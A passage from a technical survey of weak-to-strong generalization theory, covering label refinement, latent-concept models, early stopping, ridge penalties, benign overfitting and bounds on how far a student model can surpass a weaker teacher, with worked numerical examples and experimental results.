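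### Why plain training falls short in this model

Plain training here fits a single linear function to the weak labels, regularized towards the strong model's original average answer. The regularization reflects how fine-tuning is usually brief and changes only some of the weights. With many labels from a biased teacher, the student ends up on the line between the teacher and the untuned strong model.

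Suppose there are two concepts, and the untuned model uses each half the time. The squared error below is the sum of the squared differences from the task's coefficients.

| | Right concept | Wrong concept | Teacher's own error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Untuned strong model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Student, no pull | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
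| Student, halfway | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| Closest mixture of concepts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |

Without the pull, the student copies the teacher. Halfway along the line, it does better than both the teacher and the untuned model, but even the best point on the line has an error of 0.27, which more labels do not reduce. Somerstep and colleagues' negative result therefore means that plain training does not converge to the task, but it doesn't rule out a gain. If the teacher is only noisy, plain training without the pull does converge, though it needs more labels than training on true labels would.

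The last row is the mixture of the student's own concepts that is closest to the teacher. A student restricted to such mixtures cannot express the teacher's 0.6, so it drops that error. This projection shows that a large improvement is possible in principle, but nobody can compute it for a real model because the concepts are hidden.

### Having the student refine the labels

Somerstep and colleagues propose an indirect way to get a similar effect:

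1. Put a few questions with the teacher's answers into the untuned strong model's prompt.
2. Add a new question and sample the strong model's answer. This is the refined label.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then fine-tune the strong model on the refined labels.

When its prompt contained answers written in pirate style, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in the same style and correctly named Paul Newman. A refined label comes from one of the strong model's own concepts, so the teacher's answers affect which concept the strong model uses but not how well it answers.

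In the theory, the prompt updates the probabilities of the concepts by Bayes's rule. Concepts whose answers are close to the teacher's gain probability. In the table, the teacher's squared distance is 0.40 from the right concept and 2.0 from the wrong one, so the evidence favours the right concept although the teacher is biased. With *m* examples in the prompt and *N* refined labels, the student's expected error is, up to a constant factor, at most

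*D*σ²/*N* + (sum over wrong concepts of α*ₖ*/α\*) × e^(−ρ*m*)

Here *D* is the number of input dimensions, σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers, and α\* is the initial probability of the right concept. The first term is the usual error from fitting *D* coefficients to noisy labels. The second comes from the remaining probability of the wrong concepts. For a biased teacher, ρ is *c*²/(36σ²), where *c* is the teacher's overlap with the right concept (0.8 in the table). Halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed.

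The theorem explains why refinement can work, but its constants are too pessimistic to predict how many examples a real model needs. With *c* = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the second term takes about 390 examples to fall by a factor of 1,000, whereas the experiments used two to five per prompt.

### Experiments with refined labels

In the pirate experiment, GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10 on content and on style. The researchers compared refinement with two adaptations of methods from Burns and colleagues. One trained a chain of models, in which the teacher taught GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 taught GPT-4o-mini. The other trained on two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one from the strong model. The scores for GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, were:

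| Method | Content (Llama 2 teacher) | Style (Llama 2 teacher) | Content (Mistral teacher) | Style (Mistral teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 | 7.07 | 7.85 |
| Chain of models | 3.79 | 8.42 | 3.12 | 7.87 |
| Two answers per question | 7.92 | 2.38 | 7.18 | 3.57 |

The chain transferred both the style and the errors, and the paired answers mostly preserved the original model. Refinement kept most of the content and the style in this test, but in a second test, with Llama 2 as the teacher, it scored only 6.71 for style, compared with 8.65 for the chain.

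The benefit was less consistent in mathematics. Plain training on answers from small models often made GPT-3.5 worse than before, while training on refined labels improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, training on refined labels beat plain training but was little better than not tuning the model at all.

Another experiment shows how a model can select the wrong concept. The weak labels were biographies of famous women in male-dominated jobs, with deliberate factual errors. The aim was for the student to write about women more often while staying accurate. When the strong model had to infer the intended values from these biographies, it inferred harmful ones because the biographies misstated the women's achievements. The researchers therefore asked it to improve each biography instead. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 8.76 out of 10 before training, 6.81 after training on the flawed biographies and 8.77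 after training on the improved ones.

These experiments compare the student with the untuned strong model as well as with the teacher. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats its own untuned version. This requirement is useful because a student can outperform a poor teacher while losing abilities it had before training.

### The limits of refinement

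In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether refinement recovers the task exactly when data are unlimited. Their model is more general because the task may be a new mixture of the strong model's concepts instead of a single concept. They prove that plain training and refinement both leave an error that more data cannot remove.

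For refinement, the cause is confusion between concepts. If the strong model mistakes pirate answers for sailor answers 10% of the time, about 10% of the refined labels are in the wrong voice, however many labels it produces. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which confusion disappears only as the number of examples in the prompt grows without limit. Longer prompts don't help if the teacher's bias makes the right concept look like another one, a case the earlier paper excludes by assumption.

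The paper also describes an idealized procedure that does converge to the task:

1. Fit a mixture to the strong model's own outputs, to recover its concepts.
2. Fit another mixture to the weak labels, to recover the teacher's versions of the concepts and the proportions in which the teacher uses them.
3. Match each of the teacher's concepts to the nearest one in the strong model's data.
4. Combine the strong model's concepts with the teacher's proportions.

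The procedure uses only what the teacher gets right. It requires that the data determine the concepts uniquely, and that each of the teacher's concepts be clearly closer to its own counterpart than to any other. It can also converge slowly. For one class of regression models, halving the guaranteed error bound takes about 256 times as much data.

Somerstep and colleagues tried a simple version in which the strong model's data mixed a desirable and an undesirable persona. They grouped the data into clusters, chose the cluster most similar to the weak labels and trained on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, and plain training reduced accuracy. This was an easy case for clustering because they knew the data contained distinct personas. They doubt the full procedure is practical for tasks such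 as mathematical reasoning.

### What pretraining must supply in trained networks

In the latent-concept model, the concepts are complete before training on weak labels begins. Three other papers analyze gradient descent on a neural network that pretraining has only partly prepared. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), which also covers ridge regression, assumes that the student knows one part of the task and must learn the other. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student knows a small region that contains the answer. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the student starts close to the answer.

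In all three, an input is a list of *D* normally distributed numbers, and learning a feature means turning the network's weights towards a direction in *D*-dimensional space.

| | True label | What the student must have from pretraining | Weak labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moniri and Hassani | An easy function of one direction plus a hard function of another | The hard direction | Proportional to *D* |
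| Awano and Suzuki | A sum of functions, one per task, each of one direction | For each task, a subspace of *s* dimensions that contains its direction | About *s*^(3/2) |
| Yao and colleagues | A hard function of one direction | A starting point near that direction | Proportional to *D* |

Whether a direction is easy to learn depends on the shape of the function. Starting from random weights, the first step of gradient descent mostly picks up the average of label times input. This average points in the right direction if the function has a linear trend, but it is zero for a function such as *t*² − 1, because the contributions of *t* and −*t* cancel.

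In Moniri and Hassani's model, the teacher learns the easy direction in one step and misses the hard one. They compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy but specific to the language, while reasoning is hard but useful for many tasks, so a student with broad pretraining can already reason. They prove that after one step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both directions. The theorem covers only that step, and it concerns alignment rather than error. Longer training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

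Awano and Suzuki follow many steps of training a reward model. The teacher is a small network specialized in one task and nearly correct on it. The student generates inputs mostly from the subspace it associates with that task and has the teacher label them, so it searches *s* dimensions instead of *D*. Training also replaces the teacher's output *z* with *z* × e^*z*, which makes hard functions easier for gradient descent to detect. (The proof requires the function to be symmetric around zero.)

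In their simulation, *D* was 1,024 and *s* was 128. After 10,000 weak labels, the target-task neurons that had started with enough alignment reached about 0.95, where 1 is perfect alignment. Neurons for a second task kept their direction. A comparison network trained on true labels had not finished learning after 20 million labels, and many of its neurons for the second task had turned towards the first. However, the comparison network also drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and did not use the transformation, so the result does not mean that weak labels are better than true ones.

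Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its teacher because it keeps features for other tasks, which the teacher never had. On the teacher's own task, the teacher's accuracy limits the theorem's guarantee, so the theorem does not establish a gain in the sense used here. The theorem also leaves out the output layer. Ordinary training of that layer on the same labels would push the weights for the other tasks to zero, since the labels contain no information about those tasks.

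Yao and colleagues study a function with neither a linear nor a quadratic trend. With labels proportional to *D*, a randomly initialized student learns essentially nothing about it, even from true labels. They model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the task's, the student starts in a region where the gradient points towards the truth, apart from a bias of at most φ caused by the weak labels. Its squared distance from the truth then has an upper bound that moves towards

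7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ is the step size, *G* measures the noise in the gradients and μ measures how strongly the gradient pulls towards the truth.

The theorem applies only if pretraining has already brought the student close to the right direction. For three example functions, the region it covers extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from that direction, although in simulations starting points up to about 50 degrees away worked. The theorem also bounds the student's distance from the truth, not its improvement over the teacher. By the same inequality that defines the region, a teacher inside it has a squared distance from the truth of at most φ²/μ², which is less than the limit for the student. The bound therefore cannot show that the student beats such a teacher. In simulations, students beat their teacher only from good starting points, and they later drifted back towards it.

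The experiments on language models used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from different points in pretraining. Teacher models with about a billion parameters labelled which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Each checkpoint then served as a student, with a linear layer trained on those labels. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their teacher. Later students did, and their accuracy then levelled off. Pretraining was necessary here, but the experiment doesn't show whether it taught the students the task itself or just gave them better features for learning it.

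### Why plain training fails in one theory and succeeds in others

The theories disagree about plain training largely because they make different assumptions about the teacher's errors:

| Theory | Teacher's errors | Can the student reproduce them? | Result of plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somerstep and colleagues, biased teacher | Wrong coefficients | Yes, all of them | Does not converge to the task |
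| Somerstep and colleagues, noisy teacher | Independent random noise | No, the noise averages out | Converges, but needs more labels |
| Charikar and colleagues | Any kind | Only the part within its hypothesis class | Gain at least as large as the misfit |
| Lang and colleagues | Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours | Only by treating neighbours differently | Improves if expansion is high enough |
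| Dong and colleagues | Variance from the teacher's training sample | Only in shared directions, given enough labels | Drops most of the variance if the overlap is small |

Somerstep and colleagues let the student learn any linear function of the input, so it can reproduce a biased teacher perfectly. The misfit is then zero, so the theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not guarantee a gain either. If the student could learn only mixtures of its concepts, that theorem would apply, because such mixtures form a convex set that contains the task. In the numerical example, the misfit would be 0.38, and the error would fall by that amount, from 0.40 to 0.02. The disagreement is thus about whether fine-tuning limits a real model to what it already knows.

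The theories also define success differently. Somerstep and colleagues require the student to converge to the task, while the other theories mostly require a lower error than the teacher's. The student halfway between the teacher and the untuned model meets only the second standard.

### Testing for latent knowledge in a real model

One can start by sampling answers from the strong model before any fine-tuning, with and without a few examples in the prompt. If the task is one of the model's concepts, good answers should sometimes appear. A concept with a probability of 1% would be absent from 300 independent samples only about 5% of the time. This test works for open-ended questions that someone can grade, but it provides little evidence for yes-or-no questions because guessing also produces correct answers.

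Another option is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal features while the model stays fixed. Across Pythia checkpoints, Yao and colleagues found that probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student performance on the harmlessness data and predicted it better than the usual pretraining loss. But their students also trained only a linear layer on fixed features, so probe accuracy was probably close to the best the students could achieve. This makes the high correlation less surprising than it would be with full fine-tuning.

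A probe trained on many true labels may learn the task itself instead of showing that the model already knew it. It is therefore better to use few labels and run the same probe on an early checkpoint or a randomly initialized copy. If only the fully pretrained model succeeds, pretraining supplied at least the features the task needs.

The number of weak labels the student needs is more direct evidence of selection. A student that selects a known task should improve sharply after a few dozen labels and then level off, whereas one that has to learn hundreds of new directions should improve gradually over hundreds or thousands of labels. Another test is to add random errors to the labels. In the two-task example, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% reduces the evidence per label from 1.76 to 0.34 nats, so the student should need about five times as many labels but level off at the same accuracy.

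## Choosing the number of labels, the regularization and the stopping time

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students reached their best accuracy partway through training and then got worse. The errors a student inherits therefore depend on how it trains, as well as on what it can represent and what it already knows. The stopping time, the penalty on large weights and the number of weak labels all limit how closely the student imitates its teacher. Such a limit helps if it blocks more of the teacher's errors than of its correct answers.

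### Early stopping as a filter

Suppose the student trains a linear layer on unlimited weak labels by gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps and weights that start at zero. Its output splits into directions that training adjusts independently, like *u* and *v* in the coin-flip example. Each direction has a strength *s*, which is larger the more the student's features vary along it. If the teacher's coefficient in a direction is *T*, the student's coefficient *S* changes with training time *t* at the rate

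d*S*/d*t* = *s*(*T* − *S*)

and starting from zero this gives

*S* = *T*(1 − e^(−*st*))

After time *t*, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−*st*) of the teacher's value in a direction of strength *s*, whether that value is right or wrong. It reaches 63% by *t* = 1 in a direction of strength 1, but takes until *t* = 100 in a direction of strength 0.01.

Suppose the target has a coefficient of 1 in a direction of strength 1 and a coefficient of 0 in a direction of strength 0.01. The teacher has the first coefficient right but has 0.3 instead of 0 in the weak direction, so its squared error is 0.09.

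| Training time | Student, strong direction | Student, weak direction | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.029 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.190 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

At *t* = 1, the student has not learned enough of the task and is worse than its teacher. Around *t* = 5, it has learned the task but almost none of the teacher's error. By *t* = 1,000, it is a copy of the teacher.

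Now suppose the target's coefficient in the weak direction is 0.3, so the teacher is perfect. The weak labels are the same as before, and so is the student at every moment of training. But the student's error at *t* = 10 is now 0.074, and the student improves for as long as training continues. So no rule that uses only weak labels can find the best stopping time in both cases.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes how the stopping time affects networks with a random, fixed hidden layer. In these networks, the strength of a direction depends on the degree of the polynomial it represents. If the input has *d* dimensions, a student that trains for a time of *d*^γ, up to a logarithmic factor, learns the parts of the task with degree up to γ and very little of the rest.

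The filter also works for classification. For example, a teacher with the same coefficients, 1 and 0.3, may give only yes-or-no labels on normally distributed inputs. If the target has only the first coefficient, this teacher mislabels 9.3% of inputs. After one gradient step on the logistic loss, the usual loss for such labels, the student's coefficients are the teacher's, each multiplied by the strength of its direction and by a common factor that doesn't affect the labels. Their ratio is then 1 to 0.003, and the student mislabels only 0.1% of inputs. Endless training on unlimited labels would bring back the teacher's ratio.

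In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*, Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) study logistic training that stops after a finite time. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarizes research papers, they find a gain under certain data distributions even when the student has no more capacity than the teacher.

### Ridge penalties

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. With unlimited labels, the student keeps a fraction *s*/(*s* + λ) of the teacher's coefficient, which is the filter in the analysis by Xue and colleagues. In the example above, λ = 0.1 reduces the student's squared error to 0.009, a tenth of the teacher's.

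Moniri and Hassani study a case in which all directions have the same strength, so this filter cannot separate the task from the teacher's errors. An ordinary penalty shrinks both alike. The student can still outperform the teacher, but only by compensating for the teacher's own penalty being too small.

An example with a single coefficient shows why. Suppose its true value has a mean square of 1 and the teacher's estimate contains noise with a mean square of 0.25. Without shrinkage, the estimate has an error of 0.25. Shrinking it to 80% of its size is optimal and lowers the error to 0.20. Either the teacher or the student can do this, but if both do, the student is left with 64% of the original estimate and an error of 0.23.

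In the full model, the target has a squared length of 1, and the best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of dimensions, divided by the number of true labels. Moniri and Hassani prove, in the limit of many labels and dimensions, that no student beats a teacher whose penalty is at or above this value. If the teacher's penalty is lower, the outcome depends on the number of weak labels:

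- With more weak labels than dimensions, any sufficiently small penalty on the student produces a gain.
- With fewer, the student already loses part of the teacher's information in random directions. A gain then requires a teacher whose penalty is far too small, and the student's penalty must lie between two limits. For one of their simulated settings, with 500 dimensions and 416 weak labels, their error formula implies a gain only if the teacher's penalty is below about a third of its best value.

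They then let the student penalize one direction much less than the others. This direction stands for what the student learned in pretraining, and ζ is its correlation with the target. The student's error minus the teacher's is now

Δ − ζ²Δ_Γ

where Δ is the difference under an ordinary penalty and Δ_Γ is never negative. The student can shrink the teacher's noise in all other directions while keeping most of the task. In simulations, a student with a high ζ beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty, which a student with ζ = 0 could not do.

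### A near-perfect student of a near-random teacher

A student can also filter out errors while fitting every weak label exactly, as in Xue and colleagues' example of benign overfitting. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves an extreme case in which the teacher's accuracy approaches chance, while the student's approaches either 100% or 50%, depending on the number of weak labels.

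Inputs in their model consist of normally distributed features. A few "favoured" features vary more than the rest, and the sign of one of them is the true label. If the teacher trains on *n* true labels, three exponents describe the student's features:

- there are *n*^*p* features in total, many more than labels;
- *n*^*r* of them are favoured;
- the favoured features together hold a share *n*^(−*q*) of the total variance.

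The teacher has its own exponents. Its features are a subset of the student's, so the student could represent the teacher exactly. The favoured features stand out less in the teacher than in the student.

Both models use minimum-norm fitting. With more features than labels, many sets of weights reproduce all the labels, and this rule picks the set with the smallest squared length. Gradient descent from zero tends towards the same solution. A feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to have an effect, so the rule uses these favoured features where possible. It fits the remaining labels, including wrong ones, through tiny weights on the huge number of other features, and these weights have little effect on predictions for new inputs.

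Take *p* = 1.9, *q* = 1.0 and *r* = 0.3 for the student and *p* = 1.5, *q* = 1.1 and *r* = 0.3 for the teacher. With *n* = 10,000 true labels, this means:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 million | about 40 million |
| Favoured features | 15 | 15 |
| Variance of a favoured feature relative to the others | 2.5 times | 250 times |

Whether a model learns from *n* true labels depends on τ = *p* + 1 − 2(*q* + *r*). For the teacher, τ = 1.5 + 1 − 2.8 = −0.3. This is negative, so its accuracy tends to 50% as *n* grows. For the student, τ = 1.9 + 1 − 2.6 = 0.3.

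Let the number of weak labels be *n*^*u*. According to the theorem, the student succeeds if *u* exceeds the teacher's *q* + *r* minus the smaller of the student's 1 − *r* and τ. Here the threshold for *u* is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, or *n*^1.1 weak labels. Below this threshold, the student's accuracy tends to 50%, like the teacher's.

The theorem applies only if several conditions hold, and in this setting they do for *u* between 1 and 1.3:

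| Condition | In this setting |
|---|---|
| *q* is positive and below *p* − *r*, for both models | 1.0 < 1.6 and 1.1 < 1.2 |
| The student's *q* + *r* exceeds *u* | *u* < 1.3 |
| The teacher's *q* + *r* exceeds 1 | 1.4 > 1 |
| *u* is below half of (*p* + 1 + *q* + *r* for the student, minus *q* + *r* for the teacher) | *u* < 1.4 |
| The true label is the sign of one favoured feature | by assumption |
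| The teacher's favoured and other features are subsets of the student's | possible, since the student has at least as many of each |

With *n* = 10,000, the student would succeed with roughly 25,000 to 160,000 weak labels. These counts are only a guide, because the theorem concerns the limit of large *n* and ignores constant factors. In simulations with *n* = 50, accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels instead of jumping. Wu and Sahai argue that accuracy jumps from chance to perfect only if the true label depends on favoured features in exactly this simple way, and that it would otherwise move between intermediate levels.

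In this setting, the teacher is unnecessary, because the student's τ is positive and the student would also learn the task directly from the *n* true labels. The theorem covers other settings in which the strong model fails when trained on the true labels but succeeds when trained on the more plentiful weak ones. If teacher and student have identical exponents, there is no gain, so a model cannot improve itself in this way.

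### When more labels remove the gain

Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once weak labels far outnumber features, a case their theorem does not cover. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes this case for a teacher and student with the same features and the same minimum-norm fitting. Here *p* now denotes the number of features and *m* the number of weak labels. The student can improve on the teacher only if *m* is smaller than *p*, because once *m* reaches *p*, the teacher is the only linear function that fits the labels and the student copies it exactly.

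When the number of labels *m* is smaller than the number of features, the student's value in a direction of strength *s* is on average about *s*/(*s* + τ) times the teacher's, where τ makes these factors add up to *m* over all directions. Having few labels therefore acts much like a ridge penalty, but it adds some random error because the labels leave many directions undetermined.

If all directions were equally strong, every share would be *m*/*p*, and the student's expected error would be

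(*m*/*p*) × teacher's error + (1 − *m*/*p*) × error of always answering zero

If the directions were all equally strong, the student would beat only a teacher that is worse than useless.

The paper therefore assumes that the strength of the *i*-th direction is *i*^(−α), so a larger α means a faster decline. In the simulations, there were 400 features, the teacher trained on 200 noisy true labels, and the student beat its teacher from the following numbers of weak labels upwards:

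| α | Noise variance | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 | 18 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 | 39 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 29, and also 1 to 3 | 30, and also 1 to 2 |

In all four cases, the student's gain over its teacher shrinks to zero as the number of weak labels approaches 400, but too many labels don't make the student worse than its teacher.

The lower threshold exists because a student with very few labels loses more of the task than of the teacher's error. A less noisy teacher has less error to remove, so the student has to keep more of the task to beat it. For α below 2 and little noise, the threshold grows in proportion to (1/noise variance)^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 1.8, halving the noise variance multiplies the threshold by about 2.4. For α above 2, the threshold is a fixed share of the number of features, about 8.4% at α = 2.2. When the teacher is very noisy,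 even a student with two or three labels can beat it, because the student retains so little of the teacher's error.

In a further model, the student is stronger than the teacher. Each model sees the input only through random mixtures of its dimensions, and the student has more mixtures. The teacher has unlimited true labels without noise, so its only error comes from having too few mixtures. For 400 dimensions, of which 20 matter for the task, 16 mixtures for the teacher and 320 for the student, the theorem's formulas give these ranges:

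| Weak labels | Student compared with teacher |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 45 | Worse |
| 45 to 143 | Better |
| 144 to 648 | Worse |
| 649 or more | Better |

Below 320 weak labels, filtering depends on the number of labels, which must be neither too small nor too large. Around 320, the student has just enough mixtures to fit every label, but only with large, unstable weights. With many more labels, it can't fit them all exactly. Filtering then depends on the student's limited number of mixtures, and extra labels only reduce the random error. Neither "more labels are better" nor "more labels lead to copying" therefore holds across the whole table. A practitioner who sees the gain vanish at 300 labels could wrongly conclude that collecting thousands more would be pointless.

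Extra weak labels do the most harm when nothing else regularizes the student. In the ridge models of *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, more weak labels generally help once the penalty is well tuned. Discarding labels is therefore a rough substitute for adding a penalty or stopping training earlier.

### Scarce and abundant data in a network that learns features

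The results so far concern models that are linear in fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) instead analyses gradient descent on a small convolutional network that learns its own features from a linear teacher's labels. The data resemble those of Shin and colleagues, with easy-only, hard-only and overlap examples, but each input also contains a patch of pure noise. The hard signal indicates the same label whether its sign is positive or negative, so it cancels out for a linear model. The teacher therefore performs at chance on hard-only examples, while the student can use separate units for each sign.

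When data are scarce, the student reaches a near-perfect fit to the weak labels, largely by memorizing the noise patches. Whether it also learns the hard signal depends on the quantity

*N* × *b*² × *h*⁴ / (σ⁴*D*)

where *N* is the number of weak labels, *b* the share of overlap examples, *h* the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise per dimension and *D* the number of dimensions. If this is above some constant, the student's error is close to zero despite the memorization. Halving the share of overlap examples quadruples the number of weak labels needed.

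Oh and colleagues call the phase below a similar constant harmful overfitting. Their theorem guarantees only that the student's error there is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only examples, while the teacher's error is about 0.5 times that share. The student could still improve on its teacher, so the theorem does not establish failure in the sense used here.

With abundant data, the student learns the signals faster than it can memorize the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at a suitable early point in training, the student gives every training example its true label, including those the teacher mislabelled. In their experiments, accuracy later fell to about the teacher's level or lower, though they did not prove this. They attribute the drop to the mislabelled hard-only examples, which still have a large loss when the examples the student already fits hardly affect its weights any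 more. The mislabelled examples therefore come to dominate training and make the student unlearn the hard signal.

In simulations with a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, a student with 75 weak labels fitted them all and ended up near the teacher's accuracy. One with 2,000 labels finished clearly above it. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early on and then deteriorated. (The theorems require overlap examples to be much more common than hard-only ones, whereas the simulation had equal shares of 30%.)

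Oh and colleagues also tried modified images of handwritten digits. Each image showed two digits, both odd or both even, surrounded by random noise, and the models had to tell odd from even. Digits from 4 to 9 were almost too dark to see, which made them the hard signal. The averages over five runs, in percent, were:

| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 | −1.4 |
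| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. However, five runs are weak evidence for the exact shape, because the standard deviation of the students' accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4 points, as large as most of the gains.

### Overfitting to weak labels in language models

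Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before it had seen the whole dataset once. The student had not seen any example twice, so it was learning the teacher's consistent errors rather than memorizing individual labels. When the teacher and student were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

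To measure the damage, they used the true labels to pick the best stopping point for each student. They call this cheating, since the student's developers would not have those labels. On reward modelling, it raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it gave 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than stopping by the weak labels, so stopping by the weak labels achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

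The confidence term makes the stopping time matter less. For students much larger than their teachers, using true labels to choose the stopping time added about 15 points without the term and about 5 with it, because students trained with the term copied fewer of their teachers' errors.

Large capacity alone does not seem to make a student copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, even without early stopping, larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did. This would make sense if, in a large model's representation, the task lies in strong directions and a small model's mistakes lie in weak ones, but Burns and colleagues did not measure this.

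Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) followed the curve further in a much larger experiment. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, they trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next word fragment, or token. Some students were larger than their teachers. As the training data increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, these students at first had a lower loss than the teacher on real text, but their loss then rose until it matched the teacher's.

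Busbridge and colleagues attribute the end of the curve to the student's capacity. A larger student can represent the teacher's function, and it converges to that function when given enough of the teacher's outputs. They point out that this does not explain why the student was better than the teacher before then.

The rise and fall is consistent with the theories of both early stopping and limited labels. The experiment can't distinguish between them because a student that trains on more tokens both receives more labels and takes more training steps. One way to separate the two would be to train on a small fixed set of tokens for as many steps as on a large one. Unlike the students of Burns and colleagues, which were already pretrained, these students learned from scratch. Knowledge from earlier pretraining therefore can't explain their advantage, so a filter of some kind is more plausible.

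### Choosing the settings in practice

During training, a practitioner can measure how quickly the student's agreement with its teacher rises on new inputs. A fast increase followed by a slow one suggests that the student has learned the strong directions and is now learning the weak ones. But what it learns slowly may be the teacher's errors or a difficult part of the task that the teacher got right. The agreement curve can't distinguish between these, since it is the same for both versions of the example at the start of this section.

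A small set of true labels is more reliable, and choosing a stopping time takes far fewer of them than training does. Suppose two saved versions of a student disagree on 5% of inputs in a yes-or-no task. With 400 true labels, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is at most √(0.05/400), or about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop of 3 points but not one of 1 point. The practitioner needs true labels only for the inputs on which the two versions disagree, since the others don't affect the comparison.

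If the task of interest has no true labels, one can choose the settings on a similar task that does. This assumes that the teacher's errors are about as slow to learn, relative to the task itself, in both cases. The assumption would fail if the teacher's mistakes on the harder task of interest followed a simple rule, because the student could learn that rule before it learned the task.

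## Bounding how far the student can surpass its teacher

In the early-stopping example, the teacher's squared error was 0.09 and the student's fell to 0.0003. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a broad class of students cannot improve on their teachers by that much. Under the paper's conditions, the student's error is at least roughly the square of the teacher's. The paper also proves that a student can come close to this limit without pretraining, just by being larger than its teacher.

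Squared error is scaled so that a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.99 has therefore learned almost nothing.

### A narrow teacher and a wide student

Like the networks in the previous section, both models have a random, fixed hidden layer, and each hidden unit acts as one random feature. The teacher has few units and the student has very many (infinitely many in the proofs). The teacher trains on unlimited noiseless true labels, so its only error comes from having too few features. The student starts from zero, trains on unlimited weak labels and stops early.

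In the simpler of two versions, the networks are linear. The inputs have variance 1 along *k* strong directions and variance *D*^(−2/3) along *D* weak ones. The target depends only on the strong directions. The teacher has *D*^(2/3) units, each a random mixture of all the directions, so it can't reproduce a strong direction without also adding parts of the weak ones. As a compromise, it underestimates the target and has some error in the weak directions.

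How much error goes into each part follows from geometry. The best teacher that a set of features allows is the projection of the target onto those features. If its error is *L*, then

- its coefficient along the target is 1 − *L* instead of 1, which contributes *L*² to the error;
- the other *L* − *L*² is perpendicular to the target.

For example, a teacher with an error of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.9. The shortfall contributes 0.01 of that error, and the perpendicular part contributes 0.09. A student that drops the perpendicular part and keeps the rest has an error of 0.01, the square of its teacher's. The student did this in the example of Xue and colleagues, where the teacher's error was 0.40 and the student's was 0.16.

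Early stopping has nearly the same effect here, because the wide student learns the strong directions long before the weak ones. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, if training stops at the right time, the student's error is at most *kL*² with 99% probability, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where *k* is the number of strong directions and *L* is the teacher's error. With one strong direction and a million weak ones, the teacher has 10,000 units and an error of about 0.01, and the student can reach about 0.0001. In their simulations, the student's error was close to 1.12 × *L*^2.03.

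The second version uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its proved exponent is only 1.49, and the proof assumes that the features behave like normally distributed ones. The proof also requires a teacher with on the order of *d*^(2*q*) units for a target of degree *q* in *d* dimensions, or about a million for a quadratic in 32 dimensions. In simulations with a linear target in 32 dimensions, teachers with 16 to 256 units produced students with an error of about 1.18 × *L*^1.85, so the effect appears with much smaller teachers than the theorem requires.

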